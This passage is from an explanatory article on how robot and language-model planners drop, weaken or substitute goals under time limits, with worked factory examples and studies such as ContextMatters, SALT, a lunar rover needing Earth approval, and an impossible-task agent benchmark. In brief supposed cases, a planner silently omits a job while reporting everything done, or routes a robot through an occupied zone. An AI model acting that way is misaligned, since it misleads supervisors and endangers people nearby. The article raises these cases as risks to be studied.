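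An earlier safety check of the full plan doesn't automatically cover the shortened one either. The integer program ensures only that the remaining actions can be carried out according to the model. If the engineers approved the original plan because the robot refits the guard before someone starts the machine, a plan without that step needs a new check, even though it contains no new actions. Adding the constraint y_B = 1 prevents this deletion by making the guard a hard goal.

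Shortening a plan could also correct errors in goal selection. Del Toro and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work. A fast heuristic would choose the goals, and an ordinary planner would produce a plan for them. If the plan exceeded the limit, the integer program would shorten it to fit.

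## Replacing a goal with an easier one

In its best plan, the four-job robot loads the fixture and restocks the bins, which earns 15 points in ten minutes. Restocking takes six of those minutes, and the robot has to do all of it or none. Suppose it can instead restock half the bins in three minutes, for four points. It then has time to load the fixture, inspect the batch and restock half the bins, for a total of 17 points.

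No other way to split the jobs would earn more, as long as each job earns its points evenly over its minutes. Inspecting earns two points per minute, loading 1.75, restocking 1.33 and refitting the guard 1.2. Filling the ten minutes in that order gives the same plan. Some jobs can't be split like this, though. A guard held on by two of its four bolts may be worse than no guard, because it looks finished.

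If the designer thinks of the easier goal beforehand, the planner needs no new algorithm. The designer can replace "the bins are restocked" with two soft goals, "at least half the bins are restocked" and "all the bins are restocked", worth four points each. Restocking every bin achieves both and still earns eight points. Pozanco and colleagues consider the main limitation of oversubscription planning to be that someone has to specify every permitted goal in advance. Several other methods generate the easier goals themselves.

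### Weaker goals and substitutes

Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning*, define weakening in terms of the states that satisfy a goal. If Mod(G) is the set of states that satisfy goal G, then G′ is at least as weak as G when

Mod(G) ⊆ Mod(G′).

Every state that satisfies the original goal also satisfies the weaker goal that replaces it. A program can weaken a goal by removing one of its parts, by accepting any cup instead of a particular cup, by widening a numerical limit, or by adding an alternative with "or". Dropping the goal is the extreme case, because then every state qualifies.

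Substituting a goal is different from weakening it. Neither "two forks" nor "two spoons" is weaker than the other, because a table can satisfy either one without satisfying the other. The goal "two forks or two spoons" is weaker than both.

If no plan can reach the original goal, any plan for the weaker goal must end in a state that the original goal excluded. Whether the person is satisfied depends entirely on these newly permitted states, but the definition puts no condition on them.

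### Weakening a specification with counterexamples

*Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can land in any wind with four working rotors, but only in low wind with three. After a rotor fails, a verification program reports only that the drone no longer meets its specification, but an engineer or a regulator would rather know what the damaged drone can still do.

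Andrew's algorithm starts from three logical formulas. A describes the system and its environment, P_D is the desired property, and P_C is a critical property that sets the lower limit for weakening. P_D has to imply P_C. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. If A implies P_D, the desired property holds and needs no weakening.
2. If A doesn't imply P_C, stop and report failure.
3. Otherwise, take P_D as the first candidate. A solver looks for a situation that A allows and the candidate forbids. Add this situation to the candidate with an "or", and repeat until the solver finds no more.

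For the drone, P_D is (W_H ∨ W_L) → L, meaning that it can land whether the wind is high or low. The solver finds a counterexample in which the wind is high, one rotor has failed and the drone can't land. The algorithm removes the rotors from the counterexample, because the desired property doesn't mention them, and adds the rest to the candidate. The new candidate simplifies to W_L → L, meaning that the drone can land in low wind. This holds, so the algorithm stops after one round. If the engineer had made landing in high wind the critical property, the algorithm would have stopped at step 2.

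The construction implies that the result is a minimal weakening, meaning the strongest property that is still true, though Andrew doesn't prove this. The algorithm only adds situations that the system can produce, so any true property has to allow them too. The result is minimal only among properties that use the variables in P_D and P_C. If these had included the rotors, the algorithm could have found a stronger property, that the drone can land unless the wind is high and a rotor has failed. Andrew hides such variables to avoid exposing the inner workings of the system.

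The algorithm can take up to 2^N rounds for N variables, which is eight for the drone but more than a million for 20 variables. The drone is the only worked example, and the paper involves no users. "Minimal" means only that the new property permits no unnecessary situations. The algorithm does not distinguish between adding a nuisance and adding a crash, unless the critical property rules one out.

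The method requires the weakened property to hold in every situation that A allows, whereas a planner needs only one reachable state that satisfies the goal. The method could therefore establish which properties a damaged factory robot is still guaranteed to satisfy, but not which jobs the robot should do. The idea of a critical property is also useful in planning. A supervisor could allow the robot to weaken "all the bins are restocked" as far as "a third of the bins are restocked", but forbid any weakening of "four bolts hold the guard".

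When goals conflict, a program can also search for small changes to their wording. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) looks for altered specifications that are similar to the original in form or meaning. It found resolutions for all 25 specifications taken from the literature, including some that resemble repairs people had written by hand. Similar form is a poor guide on its own, because a one-word change can remove a safety requirement. Changing "always" to "eventually" in "the shared zone is always clear" permits the robot to drive through the zone while someone is standing in it.

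### Distance, past actions and cost

Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso published a method in 2023 that generates new goals during execution without a list of candidates. As Pozanco and colleagues describe it in their 2026 survey, it weighs three criteria:

- the distance between the new goal and the original one
- how consistent the new goal is with the actions already taken
- the cost of a plan that achieves the new goal.

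A designer can change the weights of the criteria to obtain different goals and then select the most suitable one.

The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the truck that is short of fuel can either unload both packages two roads from their destinations, or deliver one and leave the other five roads away. Unloading both is closer to the original goal if distance is the total number of roads remaining, which is four instead of five. But delivering one is closer if distance is the number of undelivered packages, since only one is left instead of two. Neither measure takes into account that one of the packages may be urgent.

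The criterion about past actions is harder to justify. If the robot has already carried parts to the bins, restocking half of them now takes less effort, but the effort required by the new plan reflects this because the plan starts from the current state. Counting the past work again would favour the bins merely because the robot has spent time on them. The criterion makes more sense when a planner advises a person who has departed from its plan, because the person's actions are evidence of what they want.

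Pozanco and colleagues also find that planning research lacks systematic ways to compare changing the goal with changing other parts of the task. A planner that can propose doing only half the bins and one that can request a missing wrench are usually separate programs, so neither can determine which proposal is better.

### Shorter surveys and later deadlines

Time limits are easier to relax gradually than most conditions, because a program can change them by exactly as many minutes as necessary. Yu and Williams introduced an algorithm for this in *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution* (2013). *Collaborative Diagnosis of Over-Subscribed Temporal Plans* (Yu, 2016) contrasts the algorithm with the "all-or-nothing approach" of earlier methods, most of which dropped goals or suspended constraints.

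Yu, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, illustrate the algorithm with Rich, an ocean scientist who has booked an underwater vehicle for three hours. He wants it to survey one of two asphalt mounds and then scan one of three methane seeps. His favourites are mound B, worth 100 points, and seep Y, worth 80. Even at the shortest travel times, the mission takes

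30 + 45 + 21 + 65 + 30 = 191 minutes,

where 45 and 65 are the minimum times he wants at the two sites. The conflict therefore amounts to 11 minutes, which can come from a shorter survey, a shorter scan or a longer mission.

Rich assigns a penalty to each change. Extending the mission by t minutes loses 0.1t² points, so each extra minute loses more than the last, while shortening the stop at B or Y loses one point per minute. The solution with the smallest penalty extends the mission by five minutes, because a sixth would lose more than a point, and cuts the other six minutes from the survey. This loses 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 of the 180 points, leaving 171.5. Dropping the seep would leave only 100.

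The algorithm presents this solution first. If Rich rejects part of it, the algorithm adds his objection as a new constraint and finds the next best solution.

| Rich's latest reply | Sites | Minutes at mound | Minutes at seep | Mission | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | B, Y | 39 | 65 | 185 min | 171.5 |
| Don't extend the mission | B, X | 42.5 | 57.5 | 180 min | 169.25 |
| At least 44 minutes at B | B, Y | 44 | 55 | 180 min | 169 |

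The algorithm treats extending the mission, which relaxes a constraint, the same way as shortening a stop, which weakens a goal, because both lose points. Eifler and colleagues look for the smallest relaxation, but here the smallest change isn't necessarily the best one. Visiting B and X would require only five minutes of relaxation instead of 11, but seep X is worth seven points less than seep Y.

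How close a new plan is to the original therefore depends on cost functions that the user supplies. Yu and colleagues assume that people prefer smaller changes, so costs never fall as a change grows. This assumption is mild, but the shape of the function still matters. If a survey shorter than 40 minutes produced unusable data, the first offer would be worthless even though its cost is only a few points. Rich could catch this by replying that he needs 40 minutes, but a user who didn't know about the threshold would accept a bad plan.

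Uncertain travel times require larger relaxations. A mission to B and X takes 185 minutes if every trip is as short as possible, but the trip to B alone can take anywhere from 30 to 50 minutes. A schedule fixed in advance has to work for all these times, so Yu and colleagues extend the mission to 209 minutes and lower the minimum stay at B from 45 minutes to 40. The vehicle leaves B at minute 90, which gives it between 40 and 60 minutes there, depending on when it arrives. If it can instead decide during the mission when to leave, it can stay the full 45 minutes, but the mission may take 214 minutes.

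Rich can also trade time against risk. In a simpler version of the mission, the vehicle has to be at a seep when the seep becomes active, around 1 p.m., and Rich accepts a 5% risk of failure. The algorithm's proposed solution is to extend the mission from three hours to four hours and 26 minutes. Rich could shorten the extension by accepting more risk.

This approach covers only timing requirements. *Generalized Conflict-directed Search for Optimal Ordering Problems* addresses relaxation when requirements on timing and on the system's state depend on each other, such as when a robot needs a wrench before it can start on the guard.

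### Similar destinations

A later departure doesn't help someone who has to catch a train, so Yu, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving Over-constrained Conditional Temporal Problems Using Semantically Similar Alternatives*, let a travel assistant change the destination as well. If the user wants a Korean restaurant but can't get to one and still reach the station on time, the assistant may suggest a Chinese one. Accepting a rating above 3 instead of above 4 logically weakens the goal, but replacing one cuisine with another is a substitution, so the program needs some way to judge which cuisines are similar.

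It uses word2vec, which represents each phrase as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the phrase appears. Phrases that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers, so "Korean" is closer to "Chinese" than to the name of a burger chain. The lists represent concepts rather than words alone, to distinguish Chinese restaurants from Chinese films.

Nine participants used the assistant to plan everyday errands in 54 sessions. It found a solution in 52 of them, compared with 43 when it could relax only the times. Yu and colleagues report that the participants were generally satisfied. The test was small, but it included feedback from the people the substitute goals would affect, which most work on easier goals lacks.

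### A language model proposes, a planner checks

A language model can propose easier goals without a similarity score or a database of alternatives. Musumeci and colleagues combine a language model with a classical planner in ContextMatters, a system for household robots that have a map of surrounding objects and the relationships between them.

The model first writes a planning task in PDDL from the map and the user's request. If the planner finds no plan, a validator lists errors in the task, and the model corrects them without changing the goal. If the planner finds a plan, a second program checks that every object in it exists on the map. The model changes the goal only when these attempts fail. It looks for objects with a similar function and then removes the least important restrictions. The process repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its attempt limit.

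Correcting the task first is sensible because a search may fail due to the model's mistakes, but the system may still change a goal unnecessarily. For example, if the model wrongly records a drawer as locked and never corrects this, the system may replace the forks with spoons although the forks were within reach. The system doesn't prove that the original goal was impossible or verify that the new goal is weaker by Musumeci and colleagues' definition.

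ContextMatters was tested with GPT-4o on 141 tasks in ten buildings. Some tasks were impossible as stated because necessary objects had been removed and only substitutes remained. A task counted as solved if the planner found a plan and all the objects in it existed. ContextMatters solved 91.73% of the tasks. DELTA, an earlier system that also combines a language model with a planner but keeps the goal fixed, solved 39.28%. When both systems were given a description of the actions instead of generating it, ContextMatters solved 91.54% and DELTA solved 13.89%.

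Two other baselines used language models without a classical planner. SayPlan, which Musumeci and colleagues had to reimplement, reached 46.0%, and a model that wrote the plan directly reached 71.2%. Neither went through the check for missing objects, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

The comparison with DELTA overstates the benefit of easier goals. A system that keeps the goal fixed can only fail on an impossible task, and failure is then the correct answer. A fairer comparison is with ContextMatters without goal changes, which solved 66.94% of tasks, almost 25 percentage points less than with them. Easier goals explain only part of that difference. As Musumeci and colleagues point out, each change of goal also gives the model another chance to correct errors in the planning task.

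The success rate also doesn't measure whether the new goals were good substitutes, and no one judged them. A system that was asked for three snacks and a coffee but delivered one apple would pass both checks.

In one test, a real TIAGo robot was asked to bring four snacks for children to a table. Only three were available, so ContextMatters added a can of cola. It avoided the wine, a choice Musumeci and colleagues attribute to common sense. The robot carried out the plan correctly, but some parents would prefer three snacks without the cola.

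The language model also took between 33 and 217 seconds per problem on average in the household tests, depending on the type of task. The longest average would use more than a third of the factory robot's ten minutes.

### Testing whether the robot can do what it offers

A robot with a valid plan can still fail, for example by dropping an object. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SALT, a method that predicts before a robot starts whether it will succeed. The robot follows a policy, a trained program that chooses each movement based on the current state and the requested goal.

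It relies on reachability analysis, which determines from which starting states a system can reach a target without entering a forbidden region. Let l be a number that is zero or negative when the robot has reached its target, and h a number that is positive when it has failed, for example by hitting a wall. For starting state s and goal g, the value is

V(s; g) = min over t of max{ l at time t, highest h up to time t }.

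The value is zero or negative only if the robot reaches its target at some time t without having failed before then. If it loses its grip at step 3 and lifts the object at step 5, h was positive at step 3 and the value stays positive. Jeong and colleagues train a neural network to estimate V for all goals in advance. When a person makes a request, the robot checks its value. If the value is positive, the robot looks for

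the goal g closest to the request, subject to V(s; g) ≤ 0.

With three objects on a table, the system can check them all. For positions on a floor, it samples 100 points near the requested one and widens the search until one passes the check. The person can accept or reject the suggestion.

Goals that the network judged "safe" could still fail. Its predictions were right about 95% of the time in a simulated navigation task and about 75% of the time in a simulated robot-arm task, where Jeong and colleagues deliberately chose cases near the boundary between success and failure. Roughly one in six of the goals that the network approved in those cases failed, meaning that the gripper closed without the object. Neither simulation included a person who could get hurt.

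They also compared SALT with a monitor that trains five policies and asks for help when they disagree. With the arm, the five policies raised a needless alarm in 33% of cases, compared with 13% for SALT. But they missed a failure in only 5% of cases, compared with 12% for SALT. An engineer who worries more about missed failures than interruptions might prefer the five policies.

Jeong and colleagues tested several ways to decide which alternative goal is closest to the original. One measures physical distance, one compares word embeddings, one prompts GPT-4o, and one learns from examples of which objects a particular user considers similar. In 15 cases with ten kitchen objects, the learned measure picked the best alternative 12 times, and the embeddings and GPT-4o nine times each. When the purpose was to sort the kitchen by colour, the embeddings and GPT-4o both suggested a white mug in place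 of a red one. The learned measure had an advantage because a simulated person supplied both its training examples and the correct answers.

Twenty real users from two university laboratories saw three objects and marked which ones would be acceptable in place of another, either for drinking soup or for sorting by colour. With GPT-4o or the learned measure, SALT's choices matched their answers in 70% to 100% of cases, including those in which the robot could fulfil the original request. When it couldn't pick up the red bowl, word embeddings led to an acceptable alternative in only 2% of cases for soup and 10% for sorting.

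### When the substitute misses the point

The main objection to easier goals is that a plan can satisfy the new formula without doing what the person wanted. A planner makes this more likely because it looks for the easiest way to satisfy the formula. If the goal is to restock half the bins, the robot will choose those that take the least time, which may be the nearest ones or the ones that are almost full already. The bin that is about to run out may be at the far end of the line. The four points for restocking half the bins were based on an average half, but nothing in the new goal makes the robot choose one.

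A better distance measure helps only if it captures the purpose of the request. A spoon can replace a fork for rice but not for steak, although they are equally similar in both cases. Jeong and colleagues therefore include the purpose in their measure, but even this may not be enough. For soup, 35% of their users wanted neither alternative to the red mug. A program that only ranks alternatives will suggest the closest available goal even when it is too far from the original.

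Dropping a goal also disappoints the person, but they are more likely to notice than if the robot replaces it with an easier one. A supervisor who reads "bins not restocked" will send someone to do it, but if the robot reports "bins restocked" because it has met its revised goal, the supervisor may find out only when the line stops. The robot should therefore report the original goal as unmet and describe the substitute separately.

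A limit on weakening, like Andrew's critical property, prevents the worst substitutes if the supervisor can say beforehand what would be unacceptable. If not, the robot can ask, as Rich's planning assistant and SALT do. For the bins, it might ask whether restocking half would be enough and which half matters. The answer could change the plan, because restocking the wrong half might be worth nothing instead of four points. Loading the fixture and inspecting the batch would then earn only 13 points, two fewer than the original plan, which restocks every bin.

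## Dropping goals while a plan is being carried out

The plan that loads the fixture and restocks the bins takes exactly ten minutes, so it works only if nothing delays the robot. Suppose the robot finishes loading the fixture at minute 4 and a person then stands in the shared zone for two minutes. When the person leaves, four minutes remain. Restocking takes six minutes and refitting the guard takes five, so neither fits, but the inspection takes only three. The robot gives up restocking the bins, inspects the batch and ends with 13 points instead of 15.

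The robot's 13 points are the most any plan can earn in eight working minutes, so even a planner that knew about the interruption beforehand couldn't have done better. The robot earned that many because of the order in which it did its jobs. If it had restocked the bins first, a two-minute interruption at minute 6 would have left two minutes, too few for any other job, and the robot would have ended with eight points. Without interruptions, the two orders are equally good.

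### Noticing that the plan no longer works

A monitor that only checks whether the next job can start would notice the person but might miss the lost time. Once the zone is clear, the robot can start restocking again, although it can no longer finish. The monitor therefore has to consider the rest of the plan. If b is the deadline, t the time used so far and r the time the remaining actions need, the plan's slack is

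b − t − r.

At minute 4, the slack is 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. If the robot waits even one second, it will miss the bins goal, so it can look for a replacement while the person is still in the way.

Researchers in goal reasoning treat monitoring as part of a larger cycle. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes a model with four steps:

1. Discrepancy detection compares what the agent observes with what its plan led it to expect.
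2. Explanation generation looks for a likely cause.
3. Goal formulation proposes a goal in response.
4. Goal management chooses which of the pending goals to plan for next.

The same observation can call for different responses, depending on what explains it. If the zone looks occupied because a person is in it, the robot should wait or do something else, but if a dirty sensor is the cause, waiting won't help.

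The model doesn't prescribe an algorithm for any of the steps. Pozanco and colleagues also point out that research of this kind generates and modifies goals without explicitly comparing several alternatives. A planner with soft goals can make that comparison for the factory robot. Given the current state and the four minutes left, it picks the inspection from the remaining jobs.

Aha's group later developed a more detailed model, the Goal Lifecycle. When a problem arises with a goal, the agent can continue as before, repair the plan, make a new plan for the same goal, defer the goal or drop it. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) investigates whether hierarchical task network planning, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, can support all these responses.

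### Two early robots

*Dynamic replanning in uncertain environments for a sewer inspection robot* (Adria, Streich and Hertzberg, 2004) describes MAKRO, a worm-shaped robot for pipes 30 to 60 cm wide. Radio signals don't travel far in a sewer, so MAKRO had to deal with a blocked pipe on its own. Its software deleted the pipe from the map, changed the list of goals and called an ordinary planner for a new route, to complete as many of the original tasks as possible. If the robot couldn't reach its planned exit, it looked for another manhole.

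The sewer robot MAKRO tried three ways to get past an obstacle before giving up on a pipe. It backed up a few centimetres and tried again, then lifted its head in case light waste would wash past, and finally tried to push the obstacle away. Adria and colleagues considered pushing very risky in a real sewer, because the obstacle could jam between two of the robot's segments, so they preferred to send the robot back to a manhole instead, where people could recover it. In effect, reaching a manhole was a hard goal and the inspections were soft goals. They tested MAKRO in simulation and in an above-ground pipe network, but their trials in a real sewer covered only entry, recovery and wireless contact.

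*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) used soft goals explicitly. Its search-and-rescue robot had a hard goal of bringing supplies to the end of a hallway by a deadline. It could also earn 100 points for each injured person it reported from the rooms along the way. The planner was not given the number of rooms or injured people, so it assumed that each newly discovered room held an injured person until the robot had looked inside. Each new room therefore added a goal that the robot might not have time to achieve before the fixed deadline.

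Talamadupula and colleagues tested 16 conditions with three rooms and coloured boxes in place of people. The planner made a new plan at each doorway. Under the short deadline, the robot had time to search only one room. When reporting was a soft goal that earned points, the robot searched the first room, reported the victim and skipped the other rooms to reach the end of the hallway in time. When reporting was a hard goal, the lack of time to search another room left the planner with no feasible plan after the first room in any of the four conditions, so the robot could not complete the delivery either.

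A soft goal needs a value for the robot to pursue it. When reporting was a soft goal with no value, the robot ignored every room, even with enough time to search all three. The experiment had only one reported run per condition, so it demonstrated the design but gave little evidence of its reliability.

### Securing a fallback in advance

MAKRO looked for a fallback only after something had gone wrong, when a robot may have no good options left. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that computes the fallbacks before the robot starts. A designer supplies several models of the same environment, ranked from optimistic to cautious, each with its own goal. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a corridor of three cells.

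| Tier | What the model allows | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Walking and running always work | Reach the far end undamaged |
| 2 | Both may scratch the robot | Reach the far end in working order |
| 1 | Walking may fail, and running may break the robot | Be at the starting cell in working order |

The controller starts in tier 3. If it observes something that the current model rules out, it drops to the highest tier whose model allows that observation. A new scratch drops it to tier 2, and a failed step drops it to tier 1. Each lower model must allow everything that the models above it allow.

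The controller is guaranteed to achieve each tier's goal from any state in which the robot could enter that tier, provided the tier's model is correct. Ciolek and colleagues translate the whole problem into a single planning task and prove that its solutions correspond to the controllers with this property. In the example, running would be the fastest option if tier 3 were correct. The robot never runs, because under tier 1 running could break it, and a broken robot can't achieve any of the three goals.

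This guarantee would also restrict the factory robot. Suppose the top tier assumes a clear zone and has the goal of loading the fixture and restocking the bins. The lower tier allows one two-minute interruption at any time. Its goal can't be to load the fixture and inspect the batch, because an interruption at minute 9 would leave no time for the inspection. It can be to load the fixture only if the robot does that job first. But after the interruption at minute 4, the robot would have met its lower goal and would stop, even though it still had time to inspect the batch. Replanning with soft goals would earn the six points for that inspection.

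The controller also reacts only to broken assumptions, so it can keep pursuing a goal it can't achieve. If the corridor robot starts scratched, another scratch doesn't contradict tier 3. The controller would stay in that tier and try to arrive undamaged, which is already impossible, so the planning problem has no solution.

Ciolek and colleagues tested only this small example and a variant, to show that existing software can solve such problems. The software took about 600 seconds to produce a controller with 29 states. In preliminary tests, ruling out moves from lower to higher tiers made the computation about 30% faster. A designer can run the computation overnight, but it could take much longer for a real workplace, which has far more states than a three-cell corridor.

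### When planning uses up the time

Replanning during execution uses time that the robot may need to carry out the new plan. The inspection takes three minutes, so the factory robot has to start it by minute 7. If the planner waits until the person leaves at minute 6, it has one minute to find a plan, but if it starts when the person arrives at minute 4, it has three, two of which the robot would have spent waiting anyway.

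A situated planner takes into account that execution can't start until planning ends, whereas most planners treat execution as starting at time zero, however long the search takes. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) presents the first situated planner for soft goals. For each unfinished plan, the planner considers different sets of goals that the plan might achieve and estimates how much more search each set would require, how much utility would be left unachieved and when execution would have to start. It then works on the unfinished plan with the largest expected gain per unit of planning time.

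One of their examples has two unfinished plans but only enough time to complete one. The safe one will certainly lead to a plan that loses 15 points. The risky one has a 50% chance of leading to a plan that loses five points and a 50% chance of leading to nothing. Ending up without any plan loses 100 points. The risky option therefore has an expected loss of

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5,

so the planner should choose the safe one. If it already has a plan that loses 20 points, the expected loss of the risky option falls to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5, and the risky option becomes the better choice. A quick plan such as "inspect the batch" is therefore useful even if the robot never carries it out, because it lets the planner look for something better without risking the whole ten minutes.

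Coles and colleagues compared their method with a situated planner that keeps searching after it finds its first plan. They list six tasks on which the results differed. The new method left fewer goals unachieved in five of them, and in one satellite task the number fell from 11.6 to zero. In the sixth, also a satellite task, the number rose from two to three. Because the list includes only tasks with different results, it doesn't show how often the method helps.

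### A safe stop as the last resort

Sometimes the only way to achieve a goal is an action that the robot is not allowed to take on its own. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, using a simulated lunar rover with a language model as its planner. In one mission, a power module has failed and the recorded spare is faulty too. The rover could take a module from another unit, but removing it while the power is on permanently damages a connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes 308.5 seconds. If Earth sets 925 seconds after the start, the rover has to ask within the first 616.5 seconds.

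Huang and colleagues' method, AKR, checks the planner's actions against what the rover knows. It allows a reversible action unless the rover knows that a precondition is false, because a mistake would only waste time. It allows an irreversible action only after the rover has verified every precondition, and it selects the measurements that can verify them in time and use the fewest resources. If no measurements can, or if operators on Earth refuse, the rover stops in what the paper calls a "certified hold".

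The first of three theorems shows that the rover never carries out an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the language model proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The second gives a lower bound on the cost of the checks before an irreversible action, for any method with the same standard of evidence. The cost of AKR's checks equaled this bound in 17 of 19 cases. The third guarantees that every run eventually ends with the goal verified or in a certified hold, if the planner always finds a valid plan when one exists.

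The safety theorem assumes that actions change only what their descriptions list, that conclusive measurements are correct, and that nothing changes between the last equipment reading and the action. The third theorem also requires that every action has some chance of success and that the rover never reaches a state without a valid plan.

A certified hold proves that the rover can't safely carry out one particular action during the rest of the mission, but other routes to the goal may still be open. It therefore justifies stopping only if the blocked action was the only way to reach the goal. The unsolvability certificates of Eriksson and colleagues, by contrast, rule out all plans.

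Huang and colleagues ran 254,000 simplified trials and 165 runs in a detailed physics simulation, 58 of which used AKR. AKR took no hazardous action in those 58 runs or in 21,000 simplified trials with error-free observations. A rule that acted on unverified assumptions took hazardous actions in about 7% of those simplified trials. In another 28,000 trials of the repair without a spare, Earth refused half the requests for approval. AKR completed the repair 14,022 times after approval and went into a hold 13,965 times after a refusal.

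Of the 58 detailed runs, 48 ended with the goal verified and four in a certified hold, the two outcomes the third theorem allows. The other six ended in neither. In five of them, an item ended up on the ground and the rover had no skill for picking it up from there, which broke the assumption that a valid plan always exists. In the sixth, the rover had finished the task but couldn't confirm it, so it didn't report success.

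In the detailed runs, 0.26% of the conclusive judgments about actions and 0.72% of the sensed values were wrong. The simplified trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. However, 4.69% of the readings of what the gripper was holding were wrong, which is close to the 5% error rate at which hazardous actions appeared. The trials also treated errors as independent, although a shadow could cause several at once.

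The mission clock stopped while the language model worked, which took 744 seconds in the median AKR run. Even so, in one run the model proposed the request to Earth 107 seconds too late, and the rover had to hold. If the clock had kept running, more requests would probably have missed the deadline.

AKR doesn't drop or weaken goals. A factory robot that stopped as soon as restocking became impossible would waste time it could have spent on the inspection, so it should hold only after the planner has looked for a downgraded plan. Besides providing the stops that safety standards require, the designer has to decide where the robot can safely wait. MAKRO couldn't stay in the middle of a pipe, so it had to keep enough battery charge to reach a manhole.

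### When to give up

Deadlines sometimes determine how long a robot should wait before dropping a blocked goal. Suppose the robot plans to inspect the batch and then restock the bins, for 14 points in nine minutes. At minute 3, a person blocks the way to the bins but not to the fixture. The robot can start restocking as late as minute 4 and loading the fixture as late as minute 6. If it switches to the fixture immediately, it earns 13 points. It can wait until minute 4 without risking those points, and if the person moves by then, it can still earn 14. After minute 4, it is too late to restock, so waiting gains nothing, and after minute 6 the robot loses the seven points for the fixture.

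If an action fails, the robot also has to decide how many times to try again. AKR allows one attempt based on an unverified assumption, then requires a measurement before the next. Repeating an action is useful only if something has changed. When the rover's arm missed a reset button, a fixed procedure repeated the same press and failed, whereas the language model changed the rover's parking distance or folded the arm away before pressing again.

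How often a robot should reconsider its goals depends on how long replanning takes. Talamadupula and colleagues' planner typically took about a tenth of a second, so the robot could replan at every doorway. The median call to the lunar rover's language model took 16 seconds.

Changing goals frequently can be worthwhile when the situation shifts quickly. Aha's group tested an agent in simulated air combat that reacted to seven kinds of unexpected event, including low fuel and better targets. It changed its goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles, and it won significantly more often.

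A robot that always chooses the best available plan may also switch back and forth between plans as a person steps in and out of the zone. It can avoid this by switching only when the new plan is better by a fixed margin or the current plan has become impossible. Talamadupula and colleagues' planner offers another way, because a goal can carry a penalty for failure as well as a reward for success. A penalty for failing a job the robot has already promised to do makes the planner less likely to drop it for a small gain.

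### Restoring a dropped goal

Suppose the robot has given up restocking the bins and is one minute into the inspection when the supervisor moves the deadline from minute 10 to minute 13. The robot now has six minutes left, exactly enough to restock the bins. If leaving the inspection unfinished does no harm, switching back to restocking would raise the total from 13 points to 15.

That plan again has no slack. Another two-minute interruption would leave the robot with only the fixture's 7 points. If the chance of an interruption is q, choosing the bins earns 15(1 − q) + 7q = 15 − 8q points on average. Finishing the inspection earns 13 points with or without an interruption, so the robot should restore the bins only if q is below 25%.

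It can make this comparison only if its software has kept the dropped goal. Aha describes an underwater vehicle that retreats to a safe point when it detects sonar from a hostile vessel and resumes its survey when the sonar stops. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water, which also used a simulated hostile vessel. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a similar navigation agent. If it comes to an unexpected stairway, it adopts the goal of returning to the corridor and then resumes its route, without marking the unfinished part as complete.

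Ciolek and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their controllers can't return to a higher tier, so a robot keeps its lesser goal even after a temporary fault has cleared. A hold may also be temporary. Earth rises again over the rover's site after 13.4 days, and the rover could then send the request that came too late.

After a robot drops a goal, someone else may start working on it. If the supervisor has sent a worker to restock the bins, a robot that restores that goal will get in the worker's way doing a job it no longer needs to do. Before restoring the goal, the robot should check the state of the bins and whether someone is already working on them.

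## How language-model planners handle goals they cannot all meet

The supervisor could ask a language model for a plan, describing the four jobs and what the robot can do in plain English instead of writing a formal planning task. The model might correctly answer that the robot has time to load the fixture and restock the bins. Or it might schedule the fixture, the guard and the inspection and give their total time as ten minutes, when it is 12. It could also leave out the guard and report that everything is done, or send the robot through the occupied zone to save time.

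A symbolic planner avoids these mistakes if its description of the task is correct. Its plans respect the deadline and the preconditions of every action, and a complete search can prove that the four jobs don't fit. A language model produces the sentence "this can't be done" by predicting text, so the sentence may be true but comes without a proof. The model also has no table of utilities unless the prompt includes one, and even then its plan may not follow the table.

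Dropped goals are also harder to spot in a language model's plan. In Keyder and Geffner's compilation, a plan without the guard has to contain the action *forgo(B)*, so readers can see the decision. A plan in ordinary prose needs no such entry, so the model can drop a job by not mentioning it.

### Removing a tool that the task needs

Testing whether models recognize impossible tasks requires tasks that really are impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, make them out of solvable ones. Their method, FeasiGen (May 2026), starts from tasks in which an agent has a fixed list of tools, such as functions for looking up a customer or making a payment. It has three steps:

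1. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempt the original task.
2. If all three succeed, the program finds the tools that every successful attempt used.
3. It removes those tools from the list.

If T is the full list and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that the three models used, the agent in the impossible version gets

T ∖ (S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃).

Cheng and colleagues obtained 1,036 tasks this way from four existing collections. The method doesn't prove that a task is impossible, since all three models could have overlooked the same alternative. Two annotators therefore checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed 94.7% as impossible. In eight of the 15 others, a remaining tool could replace the one removed. For example, the program had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine.

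Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. They instructed each model to check first whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply STOP and name what was missing. They also told it not to substitute its own knowledge for a missing tool. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Model | Solvable tasks completed | Impossible tasks continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
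| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
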